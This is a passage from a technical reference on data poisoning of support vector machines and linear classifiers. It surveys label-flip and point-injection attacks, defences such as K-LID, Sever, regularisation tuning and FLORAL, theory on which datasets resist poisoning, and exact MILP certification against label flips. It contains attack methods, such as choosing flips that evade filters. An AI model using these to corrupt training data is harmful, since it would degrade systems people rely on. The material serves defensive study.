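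An attacker, however, will choose label flips that reinforce one another rather than flip labels independently. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) make this objection in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* and test the kernel correction. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, with 10% of labels flipped by the *alfa-tilt* attack, the correction raised the accuracy of an RBF SVM from 88.6% to 93.0%. With clean labels, it lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 94.0%. The defender in these tests knew the share of flipped labels and set μ accordingly, while the attacker did not account for the correction.

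Weerasinghe and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2021, which gives suspicious points less weight. It relies on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, describe it as the smallest number of variables needed to represent the point, and cite evidence that it indicates how much of an outlier the point is. A common estimate uses the distances r_1 to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

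LID ≈ −1 / (average of ln(r_i / r_k))

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. If they are at 11, 12, 13 and 14, it is about 8.5. An isolated point tends to get a high estimate because all its neighbours are at nearly the same distance.

The version for SVMs, K-LID, measures distances in the kernel's transformed space, where the squared distance between x and z is K(x, x) + K(z, z) − 2K(x, z). A weighted SVM then gives each point its own cap on α, so a suspicious point can still contribute, but less than the others. This works only if the attack points have unusual LID values. Bal and colleagues add that accurate LID estimates take a lot of computation.

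In their tests on the crescents, K-LID did well against one attack, by Paudice and colleagues, which flips labels one after another to raise the error. With 25% of labels flipped, K-LID was 90.0% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a plain SVM. But when the attacker flipped the labels of the points farthest from a linear boundary, K-LID's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the plain SVM's and was worse at the two highest levels of poisoning. These attacks did not take K-LID into account either.

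### Removing points with outlying gradients

*Sever*, the gradient-based filter described earlier, scores each point by its effect on training. For an SVM without an offset, the gradient of a point's loss is −y x if the point violates the margin and zero otherwise. The size of the violation does not change the gradient, so *Sever* can detect an attack point with a moderate loss as easily as one with a very high loss.

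A point's score is the square of its gradient's deviation from the average gradient, measured along the direction in which the gradients vary most. The version with a proof picks a random threshold between zero and the highest score and deletes every point that scores above it. The version used in the experiments deletes a fixed share of the points, starting with the highest scores.

This limits the damage because outliers that shift the average gradient also increase the variance. Suppose a share ε of the training set consists of outliers whose gradients all deviate from the average by a in the same direction. They add about εa² to the variance in that direction and shift the average gradient by about εa. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the filter can keep deleting points until the variance of the remaining gradients is about σ² or less in every direction.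 Any remaining outliers then have an a of at most about σ/√ε, so they shift the average gradient by at most about σ√ε. This limit does not depend on the number of features, whereas the possible damage grows with that number under simpler filters.

For the hinge loss, the proof requires that the inputs are not too spread out and that few of them lie near any flat boundary. The average loss on new data is then within a multiple of ε^(1/4) of the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is 0.32, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for an SVM with an error of a few per cent.

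The measured results are much better. One experiment used artificial data with 500 features, poison fractions (ε) from 0.005 to 0.03, and 56 versions of the attack at each fraction. A linear SVM had an error of 5.8% on clean data. Under attack, the error with *Sever* never exceeded 9.05%. With the loss filter, the error exceeded 30% at ε = 0.015 under the version of the attack that raised it most.

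Two rounds of deletion were not always enough on the Enron spam data. At ε = 0.03, the error was at most 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but substantially higher for the other six, reaching 13.5%. In those six, some attack points satisfied the margin after the first training run, so their gradients were zero and the filter missed them. Once the filter had deleted other attack points, the retrained SVM no longer fitted the missed points, and they received high scores. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six.

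These attacks came from the method that Koh and colleagues designed to evade simpler filters. Reporting the most harmful of many settings makes the test harder, but an attacker who optimised the points against *Sever* itself might do more damage. The defender also used the true fraction of poisoned points to decide how many to delete, a kind of knowledge that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call unrealistic. They write that a wrong estimate of this fraction can harm the model whether or not there is an attack, and that the assumptions behind methods such as *Sever* usually fail when the attacker also tries to avoid detection. Their experiments concern regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class.

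### Does stronger regularisation help?

The simplest change a defender can make to an SVM is to lower C, which strengthens the regularisation and limits each point's weight. Lowering C reduced the damage in the 2018 experiments on transferring attacks between models.

Koh and colleagues found the opposite on the Enron data, where test error under the sphere filter generally rose with stronger regularisation. They prepared attack points for one level of regularisation and varied the victim's level from a tenth to ten times that value. At the weakest level, the error was below 10% under their gradient-based attack but still 22% under the min-max attack. They therefore suggested that defenders might want less regularisation than they would otherwise choose.

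Their explanation is that a strongly regularised SVM cannot fit both the clean data and the attack points. For example, suppose an SVM without an offset is trained on 100 clean points, 25 at each of four places. The positive points are at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the negative points are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the first feature alone determines the label. The attacker adds five points at (0, 12) with the label +1, so ε = 0.05.

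| C | w without the attack | w with the attack | Clean points misclassified after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1.17, 0.08) | none |
| 0.001 | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.06) | half |

With C = 1, the clean points can take on enough weight to offset the attack, and the SVM fits all 105 points. With C = 0.001, every point, clean or attack, has the maximum weight. The clean points therefore cannot gain weight to offset the attack points, which have more effect on w because they lie farther from the origin. Lowering C further would shorten w but not change its direction, so the same half of the clean points would remain misclassified.

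Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that earlier studies were too pessimistic because they kept the level of regularisation fixed as the attack grew. A real defender could choose it again after the attack. They assume that the defender has a small validation set of trusted examples, and write the problem as

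minimise over λ, maximise over the attack points: L(w)

where w results from training on the poisoned data with the penalty ½ e^λ ‖w‖²

L is the loss on the trusted examples, and a higher λ means stronger regularisation. The algorithm moves the attack points in the direction that increases L and moves λ in the direction that reduces L. It computes the gradients with a method similar to back-gradient optimisation.

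The experiments used logistic regression on two pairs of image classes and on the Dogfish data. The attacker knew the value of λ in every case. With a very small λ, or with the value that worked best on clean data, the error rose sharply under attack. With a very large λ, it rose only slightly, but the model was already inaccurate without an attack. With λ chosen on the trusted examples, the model did as well without an attack as it did with the clean-data value, and its error rose much less under attack. The λ chosen this way also increased with the number of attack points.

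*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extends their earlier experiments to neural networks and to L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The attacks replaced up to 35% of the training set, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.54. Choosing λ on trusted data again gave good accuracy both with and without an attack. In a two-dimensional example with a single attack point, the best λ was highest when the point lay where it could do the most harm.

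Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that they cannot compare their results directly with those of Koh and colleagues, because the two groups assume different attackers. The differences explain much of the disagreement. The sphere filter had already removed distant attack points, the ones strong regularisation guards against most. The Enron attacks also stayed the same while the victim's setting changed, and nobody adjusted that setting on trusted data. In the small example above, even a few trusted examples of each kind would show that C = 0.001 misclassifies half of them and that C = 1 does not.

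The best level of regularisation therefore depends on the attack, and a defender needs reliable data to find it. Both papers tested attackers who knew about the defence, which few other studies of defences do. But a gradient search may miss the worst attack, and neither paper tested an SVM, so the benefit of choosing C this way against a strong attack has not been measured.

### Adversarial training against flipped labels

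Adversarial training, a common defence for neural networks against manipulated inputs, exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. Bal and colleagues adapted it to flipped labels with a method called FLORAL, in which a kernel SVM is trained over repeated rounds against a simulated attacker. They describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The SVM's current dual variables, α, are the first move, and the attacker responds by flipping the labels of points with large α.

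The attacker maximises the total weight of the flipped points rather than the SVM's loss, so the two players have different objectives. Bal and colleagues argue that an attacker who maximised the hinge loss would flip points far from the boundary, where wrong labels are easy to spot. Sorting the points by α is also much faster than searching through sets of flips.

Each round has four steps:

1. Find the B training points with the largest α.
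2. Choose k of them at random and flip their labels, leaving the others as in the original data. Call the resulting labels ỹ.
3. Calculate z = α − η(Q̃α − 1), where Q̃_ij = ỹ_i ỹ_j K(x_i, x_j) and η is the step size. This is one gradient step on the dual problem with the new labels.
4. Replace α with the weights closest to z that lie between 0 and C and satisfy Σ ỹ_i α_i = 0.

The four points on a line illustrate one round. After ordinary training, the points at 1 and −1 each have a weight of 0.5, and the outer points have none. If the attacker flips the label of the point at 1, the weighted sum of the points becomes zero, so with η = 0.1 the gradient step raises every weight by 0.1. Step 4 must then balance one positive point against three negative ones, so it gives a weight of 0.47 to the point at 3, 0.23 to each of the points at 1 and −1, and none to the point at −3. The flipped point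 has lost more than half its weight, and the point at 3, which started with no weight, now has the largest.

If the training data already contain wrong labels, the simulated attacker sometimes flips one back. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the planted label flips in the crescents data.

They also prove that the weights converge if they start close enough to an equilibrium, where neither the weights nor the flips change. Near the equilibrium, the ranking of the weights stays the same, so the attacker keeps flipping the same labels. Each gradient step then reduces the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor. They separately prove that the weights converge from any starting point if label flips have little effect compared with the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest weights.

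The proof does not fully cover the algorithm. It assumes that the same weights always lead to the same flips, but step 2 chooses at random. It also requires a gap in the ranking, and there is no gap when there are more than k error support vectors, because they all have the same weight, C.

The constant factor is also a problem. The proof measures distance by the largest difference in any single weight. By that measure, a small step size guarantees a reduction only if each K(x_i, x_i) exceeds the sum of the absolute kernel values between x_i and all the other points. With an RBF kernel and γ = 1, two neighbours at a distance of 0.5 from x_i break this condition, since their kernel values of 0.78 add up to 1.56 and K(x_i, x_i) is 1. For distinct inputs under the RBF kernel, the local result can still be proved with ordinary Euclidean distance, which step 4 never increases.

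The main experiment used 500 training points from the crescents and flipped the labels of those farthest from a linear boundary. All the SVMs had an RBF kernel with C = 10 and γ = 1. The table gives accuracy on clean test data at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | Plain SVM | Kernel correction | K-LID | Curie | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
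| 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.0% | 69.7% | 76.8% |

FLORAL has a clear advantage from 15% upwards, and it loses almost nothing on clean labels. The comparison is not entirely even. Bal and colleagues gave the kernel correction and Curie the true share of flipped labels, but they tried several numbers of flips per round for FLORAL and reported the best result.

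FLORAL's results against other attacks were more mixed. When *alfa-tilt* flipped 25% of the labels on the digits 1 and 7, FLORAL reached 78.8%, compared with 71.3% for a plain SVM. But when *alfa* flipped 10% of the labels on the crescents, FLORAL reached 90.2%, while a method by Paudice and colleagues that relabels points to match their neighbours reached 95.4%.

In a larger test on 20,000 IMDB reviews, the SVMs used features from RoBERTa, a neural network for text. With 40% of labels flipped, RoBERTa's own accuracy fell to 77.2%, while FLORAL reached 86.4%. But a plain SVM on the same features reached 85.8%, so most of the gain came from using an SVM on those features, and adversarial training added only 0.6 points.

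Bal and colleagues fixed all the poisoned datasets before FLORAL began training, so none of these attacks were tailored to it. They acknowledge that it may work less well against other attacks. An attacker who knew the method could exploit the narrow range of flips it trains on. FLORAL's simulated attacker targets points with large weights, but several of the strongest label attacks flip reserve points, whose weight in the clean SVM is zero.

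## Why some datasets resist poisoning without any defence, 2023

Some datasets seem to resist poisoning even without the defences described so far, which alter the training data or the training itself. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the strongest known attacks against undefended linear SVMs. The four attacks mostly did similar damage to any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. At ε = 0.03, the best attack raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on the digits 1 and 7, and by 31.9 points on the Enron emails.

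The four attacks were the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, which Koh and colleagues had designed to get past filters, and the model-targeted attack of 2020. The datasets were three pairs of digits (1 and 7, 6 and 9, 4 and 9), Dogfish, Enron, and Adult, a collection of census records. Suya and colleagues also made a filtered version of Enron by removing the 3% of emails nearest the clean SVM's boundary. Running the attacks on IMDB would have taken too long, so Suya and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' results for that dataset, which include filters.

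The attack points only had to stay inside a box. For digits, each pixel had to lie between 0 and 1. For Dogfish and Enron, each feature had to stay between its smallest and largest values in the clean data.

The attacker also knew the test data, which distorted the results on Dogfish. With ε = 0.03, the attack raised the error to 31.8% on the test images but only to 6.5% on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues therefore took both sets of images into account and reported a final error of 8.7%, a rise of 7.9 points. (Their text gives the rise as about 9 points, which is closer to the final error.)

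### What an optimal attack is

A dataset that resists four attacks might still be vulnerable to a fifth, so Suya and colleagues defined the best possible attack. Given n clean training points, this attack adds the set of at most εn permitted points that maximises the trained classifier's error on the distribution the clean data came from. The attacks in earlier sections instead maximised a loss on a finite sample.

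A second definition replaces the training set with the distribution itself. The attacker chooses a distribution of attack points, μ_p, and a weight δ of at most ε, and the victim's classifier h minimises

expected loss of h on clean data + δ × expected loss of h on μ_p

This version is easier to analyse because it does not depend on which examples the victim collected. A theorem shows that, with high probability, the errors under the two optimal attacks differ by at most 2ρ√(τ/κ). Here τ is the largest likely gap between average training loss and expected loss for any classifier, κ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and ρ limits how fast the error can change with the classifier's parameters.

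For a suitably regularised linear classifier, τ shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as much data. The theorem also requires the loss to curve upwards in every parameter. An ordinary SVM does not quite satisfy this, because its penalty covers w but not the offset b.

By another theorem, an optimal attacker never does less damage by using the whole budget, as long as clean examples are allowed as attack points. The attacker can use any leftover budget on a mixture of clean and attack points in the proportions already present, which leaves the trained classifier unchanged. An attack that does less damage with more points is therefore not optimal. Several tested attacks did this on Enron, so the 31.9-point rise there may understate the possible damage.

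### Two bell curves on a line

Suya and colleagues found the exact optimal attack for a case with one feature. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and both classes are equally common. Attack points must lie between −u and u. The classifier is f(x) = wx + b, where w is 1 or −1.

An optimal attack needs only two kinds of point, positive ones at −u and negative ones at u. Any point that violates the margin pulls on b with the same strength, wherever it lies. Moving a positive point to −u or a negative point to u keeps that pull and increases the point's loss.

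For example, suppose the class centres are at −2 and 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.03. The clean boundary is at 0, with an error of 2.28%. If the attacker puts all the poisoning points at u with the label −1, the boundary moves right. More positive examples then violate the margin and pull the boundary back, so it moves only 0.12 and the error rises to 2.36%.

The attacker can do far more damage by reversing the classifier, so that w = −1. Suppose half the attack points are at each end. Their average hinge loss is 1 + u under the original classifier and zero under the reversed one. Reversal raises the average loss on clean data from 0.08 to 3.00, so it pays off for the victim's training when

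0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 2.92

which requires u to be at least about 96. The error is then 97.7%. If u is only 20, the attacker needs an ε of about 0.14.

With σ = 2, the classes overlap more, the clean error is 15.9%, and reversal becomes possible at a u of about 88 instead of 96. Widely separated classes with little spread are thus harder to reverse, although a successful reversal does more damage to them.

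Because this example restricts w, the error either barely changes or becomes almost total, which does not resemble the results on real data. An ordinary SVM can also shorten w, and does so when a long w would give extreme attack points too large a loss. The boundary is at −b/w, so once w is small, a slight change in b can move it a long way. When Suya and colleagues let w vary in simulations, the error grew gradually with u once u was large enough, and it grew more for classes with more spread.

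### A bound for any dataset

For general data, they proved an upper limit instead of an exact optimum. With the hinge loss, it is

error after any attack ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + Size)

where the clean loss is the expected hinge loss of the clean SVM, and Size is the difference between the highest and lowest values of w·x over all permitted attack points.

The proof adapts the 2017 bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, which is the clean loss of any fixed classifier plus ε times its highest loss on a permitted point. The proof uses the clean SVM as the fixed classifier. Its loss on any permitted point is at most 1 + Size if its boundary passes through the permitted region.

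The bound can be very loose. In the example with σ = 1 and u = 20, it is 0.08 + 0.03 × 41, or about 1.31, while the true worst error is 2.36%. Replacing the clean SVM with a different classifier can tighten the bound. Suya and colleagues searched for the best one and obtained approximate limits of 20.1% for the digits 1 and 7 and 34.9% for Dogfish. The best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The theory therefore does not rule out a much stronger attack on the digits than any they tested.

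### Separation, spread and room for attack points

The bound depends on Size directly and on the clean loss, which is low when the classes are far apart and compact. This gives three quantities to compare, all measured along the clean SVM's weight vector w:

- Sep is the distance between the average values of w·x in the two classes.
- SD is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes, from the average of their variances weighted by class size.
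- Size is the range of w·x over the permitted attack points, as above.

Doubling w would double Sep, SD and Size without changing any classification, so Suya and colleagues compare the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Higher ratios should mean more resistance to poisoning.

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error, in points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
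| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB (with filters) | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios separate the resistant datasets from the vulnerable ones, but they do not rank the datasets exactly. Clean error is a much worse guide. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error and the largest rise, while Adult has the highest clean error and a small rise.

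Enron's Sep/Size is low because its Size is large. For a box, Size is the sum over all features of the absolute value of the weight times the width of the permitted range. An ordinary email contains a small part of Enron's 5,166-word vocabulary, but the box permits a point that contains every word indicating spam at its highest count, and such a point can score far higher than any real email.

Adult's place in the table depends on the choice of test examples. Suya and colleagues computed the ratios only on examples that the clean SVM classifies correctly, because the rise in error comes from examples that an attack newly misclassifies. When all test examples are included, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, while the other datasets change much less. Leaving out misclassified examples also makes any two classes look better separated, especially when many examples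 are misclassified.

To test whether the ratios reflect causes, Suya and colleagues altered the data for the digits 1 and 7. When they let attack pixels range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, Sep/Size fell to 0.02 and poisoning raised error by 15.6 points instead of 2.4. Sep/SD did not change, so this is good evidence that the range of values available to the attacker matters, although no real image has such pixels. They also replaced examples far from the boundary with copies of examples near it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and poisoning raised error by 8.1 points, but Sep/Size also fell by about half, so the test does not isolate the effect of spread.

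### What filters and better features change

A filter reduces Size by excluding the most extreme attack points. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 but left Sep/SD at 1.18. The attack still raised the error by 25.6 percentage points, compared with 31.9 without the filters. Dogfish has a lower Sep/Size than filtered Enron, yet it is far more resistant. Restricting the attack points is therefore not enough to protect a dataset whose classes lie close together relative to their spread.

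Better features can improve both ratios, Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Suya and colleagues trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, used them to convert pictures of trucks and ships into features, and then poisoned linear classifiers trained on those features. Deeper networks trained for longer gave higher ratios, and poisoning then raised the error less. The correlation between each ratio and the rise in error was −0.98. When the networks had never seen trucks or ships, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. The defender in these tests had a clean network and could reject any point with a feature outside its normal range.

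Adding more features can make poisoning easier. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied linear and logistic regression trained with defences that limit each example's influence. If the clean inputs have no preferred direction and there are many features, each input gives little information about the right classifier. An attacker can point every attack example in the same harmful direction, which makes each about √D times as influential as a clean one, where D is the number of features. Hoang proved that, given enough clean data, the attacker can make any chosen model a stopping point of training once D reaches 169/ε².

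At ε = 0.03 that is about 188,000 features, more than any dataset in the table has. The proof also requires billions of clean examples with that many features, so it does not explain the results on Enron or IMDB. But Hoang's experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed the same trade-off at a practical scale. Extra features made the classifier more expressive but also gave the attacker more directions to exploit.

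### Why the 2012 digits looked so fragile

The resistance of the digits 1 and 7 seems to contradict the best-known result of 2012, in which a single attack point raised the error on pairs of digits to 15–20%. The comparison below includes 1 and 7 throughout, but the 2012 ranges also cover two other pairs.

| Experiment | Clean training images | ε | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, best of five starts | 100 | 0.01 | 15–20% |
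| 2012, average without restarts | 100 | 0.042–0.064 | 15–20% |
| 2020, model-targeted attack | 13,007 | 0.48 | 14.1% |
| 2023, best of four attacks | 13,007 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

The share of poison does not explain the difference, since the 2023 attackers could add about 390 points, a share three times that of the single-point attack.

Part of the difference arises because Biggio and colleagues kept the best of five starts for their single-point result. But an attacker on the full dataset still needed about 7 to 11 times the poison fraction to do damage similar to their average without restarts.

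Most of this remaining gap probably comes from the number of training images, since 100 images leave many directions of w almost unconstrained, while 13,007 leave far fewer. The later attacks were more advanced, which should have favoured the attacker.

Dogfish supports this explanation. It has more features (2,048) than training images (1,800), and adding about two attack points (ε = 0.001) raised its test error from 0.8% to 9.5%. Error on the clean training images rose only from 0.1% to 0.8%, so almost all the damage was in directions that the training images did not constrain. But the attacker's knowledge of the test images made those directions easier to find.

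Regularisation may account for some of the gap. Relative to the average loss per example, the penalty on w was about nine times as strong in the 2023 SVMs as in the 2012 ones. Suya and colleagues report that their conclusions hardly depend on this setting, but none of the experiments changed the number of images alone, so the exact contribution of each factor is unknown.

The theory's results describe the data distribution, and they apply to a training set only if it is large enough to represent that distribution. They therefore do not predict the damage to a training set of 100 images, which can be easy to poison even when the distribution it came from is hard to poison.

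### Other learners and other attacks

The theorems cover only linear classifiers. For neural networks, Suya and colleagues computed the ratios from the features that feed the last layer. This worked when they compared MNIST and CIFAR-10 under similar small networks, but failed when they used a much deeper network for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 then had higher ratios than MNIST but a larger rise in error. They did not test non-linear kernels. With an RBF kernel, the box of permitted inputs becomes a curved set in the transformed space, which makes Size hard to calculate.

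Averages over a dataset are also a poor guide to targeted attacks, because some test points are much easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 900 attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, with each picture targeted once for each of the nine wrong labels. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks always succeeded and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that, when attackers can only change training labels, calculating a dataset's robustness for a chosen test point is NP-complete, even with linear classifiers. They computed bounds instead, which was fast enough in practice for many public datasets.

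Indiscriminate relabelling also needs a separate theory, because the attacker cannot choose where the points lie. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proved that a linear SVM loses almost no accuracy when an attacker relabels a constant share of its training data, if two conditions hold. The classes must be separated by a margin of at least a constant times 1/√d, where d is the number of features and inputs have length at most 1. The data must also be spread fairly evenly in all directions, so that few examples are isolated from the rest.

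Because m relabelled examples point in different directions, their combined pull on w is only about m/√d, whereas m freely chosen attack points can all pull the same way with a total strength of m. Hoang's analysis gives the same factor of √d between the two kinds of attack.

Talwar's conditions are demanding. Xiao and colleagues brought the error close to 50% by flipping 20% of the labels, but their datasets may not meet these conditions. The proof also requires about as many examples as features, which rules out the RBF kernel because its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Talwar left open whether the result extends to ordinary kernel SVMs.

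## Computing the exact worst case, 2024 to 2026

The 2017 certificate bounds the average loss under attack, but it doesn't guarantee any individual prediction. If a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know whether a few wrong labels in the training data could have changed that decision. A proof that the error rate stays below 8% doesn't help, because the applicant may be among the 8%.

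A certificate for a single prediction is a proof that the retrained model gives the test point the same label after every permitted change to the training data, though that label may still be wrong.

For label flips, a defender can compute such a certificate from data that may already be poisoned. Suppose the certificate covers every set of labels that differs from the observed labels in at most three places. If an attacker flipped three labels or fewer, the correct labels are one of those sets, so training on them would have given the same prediction. This assumes the defender chose C and the kernel without using the labels. The 2017 calculation, by contrast, requires the clean data.

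### Turning SVM training into constraints

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, produced the first such certificate for kernel SVMs under label flips. Their SVM has no offset b. Let y be the observed labels of m training points, ỹ the labels after the attack, and x_t a test point that the SVM trained on y classifies as positive. The attacker wants to

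minimise over ỹ: f(x_t) = Σ_i α_i ỹ_i K(x_i, x_t)

where α solves the SVM's dual problem for the labels ỹ, and ỹ differs from y in at most r places

If the minimum is above zero, no set of r flips changes the prediction. Finding the minimum is a bilevel problem, which Sabanayagam and colleagues convert in four steps into a form that standard software can solve.

The first step replaces training with its KKT conditions. For every training point i, these are

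ỹ_i f(x_i) − 1 = u_i − v_i, with u_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0

u_i α_i = 0 and v_i (C − α_i) = 0

Here v_i is the point's hinge loss, and u_i measures how far the point lies beyond the edge of the margin on the correct side.

The second step models the attacker. Each label becomes ỹ_i = 2q_i − 1, where q_i is a binary variable. The term 1 − y_i ỹ_i is 2 for a flipped label and 0 for an unchanged one, so the linear constraint Σ_i (1 − y_i ỹ_i) ≤ 2r limits the attacker to r flips.

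In the third step, two more binary variables, s_i and t_i, assign each point to one of the sets R, E and S:

u_i ≤ M_i s_i and α_i ≤ C(1 − s_i)

v_i ≤ N_i t_i and α_i ≥ C t_i

If s_i = 1, then α_i = 0 and the point is a reserve point. If t_i = 1, then α_i = C and the point is an error support vector. If both are 0, then u_i and v_i are 0 and the point lies on the edge of the margin. The constants M_i and N_i must be large enough not to exclude any valid solution. They are hard to find for many bilevel problems, but here they follow from the limits on α, which give M_i = C Σ_j |K(x_i, x_j)| − 1 and N_i = C Σ_j |K(x_i, x_j)| + 1.

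The fourth step removes the remaining products of variables. The score contains α_i ỹ_i, which a linear program cannot handle directly. A new variable z_i takes its place, with the constraints

−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i

α_i − C(1 − ỹ_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + ỹ_i) − α_i

Suppose C = 1 and α_i = 0.3. The first line limits z_i to between −0.3 and 0.3. If ỹ_i = 1, the second line requires z_i to be between 0.3 and 1.7, so z_i must be 0.3. If ỹ_i = −1, the second line requires z_i to be between −1.7 and −0.3, so z_i must be −0.3. In both cases z_i equals the product ỹ_i α_i. The KKT conditions also contain products ỹ_i z_j, and the same method works for them because one factor is again 1 or −1.

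The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver splits the problem into cases by fixing binary variables and discards any case that provably cannot improve on the best solution found so far.

The four points on a line from the start of this reference show what a solution looks like. The positive points are at 1 and 3, the negative ones are at −1 and −3, and C = 1. Without an offset, clean training gives f(x) = x, so a test point at 2 has a score of 2. This is the solution after the attacker flips the label of the point at 3:

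| Training point | Label | α | u | v | s | t | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (flipped) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −3 | −1 | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4/9 |

The weight w, which is the sum of each z times its point, is 1/3, so the test point's score falls to 2/3. Every other single flip also gives w = 1/3, which certifies the prediction against one flip. Flipping both outer points gives w = −1/3 and a score of −2/3, so two flips can change the prediction.

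The certificate is exact because no step involves an approximation. The dual problem is convex for every set of labels, so the KKT conditions can replace the training problem. The new variables equal the products they replace, and the constants exclude no valid solution. All optimal α give the same score, even when there is more than one. A positive minimum proves that the prediction is safe, and a negative minimum comes with a set of label flips that changes the prediction. The heuristic flip attacks of 2011 to 2015 could find such flips but could not prove a prediction safe.

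### One test point or the whole test set

Certifying test points one at a time lets the attacker choose different flips for each, but a real attacker poisons the training set only once. If each of ten predictions depends on a different label, an attacker with one flip can change any one of them, but not two. Certifying each prediction separately would then certify none of them, although at least nine are certain to stay the same.

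Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also compute a collective certificate. They add a binary variable for each test point, equal to 1 if that point's prediction changes, and find the single set of label flips that changes the most predictions.

They applied both certificates mainly to graphs, where the task is to classify nodes. In one dataset, Cora-MLb, the nodes are 1,245 scientific papers on two topics and the links are citations. Only 20 papers have labels for training. The table shows the share of 50 test predictions that stay the same under the worst set of flips, averaged over five runs. The first two models use the citations, while the third uses only each paper's own features.

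| Labels flipped, of 20 | Graph convolutional network | Linear graph network | Network without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

With four flips, the separate certificates cover no predictions, while the collective certificate covers more than 40% for both graph models. The collective certificate's share hardly falls between three and six flips, and a similar plateau appears with other datasets and models. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know the cause. One possibility is that a few flips can make the model give every paper the same label. Papers that already had that label would keep it, and changing those predictions would take many more flips.

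The ranking of the models differed between datasets. Using the graph generally helped against small attacks, but with ten flips the network without the graph kept the most predictions on Cora-MLb.

A task with more classes can be much more fragile. On Citeseer, a citation graph with six topics and 120 labelled papers, the graph convolutional network was 66% accurate. Only 10.7% of its predictions were both correct and certified against one flip, and none were certified against two.

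Certifying one test point took seconds to minutes on the two-class citation graphs and 1 to 30 minutes with six classes. The collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average for Cora-MLb and occasionally up to three days. The main obstacle is the number of labelled points, because the MILP has three binary variables and m product variables for each labelled point. According to later work by some of the same researchers, the method is practical only up to a few hundred training points.

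Sabanayagam and colleagues consider it infeasible to check every set of label flips beyond one or two flips. That seems too pessimistic for their smallest datasets, since there are only 60,460 ways to flip up to six of 20 labels, and training an SVM on 20 points is fast. With 120 labels, however, there are more than 3.6 billion ways to choose six, so larger problems need a more efficient method.

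### From SVMs to neural networks

The models in the table are neural networks, but the certificate treats each one as an SVM with a special kernel. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similarly two inputs affect a network's parameters:

K(x, x′) = the average of ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) over random initial parameters

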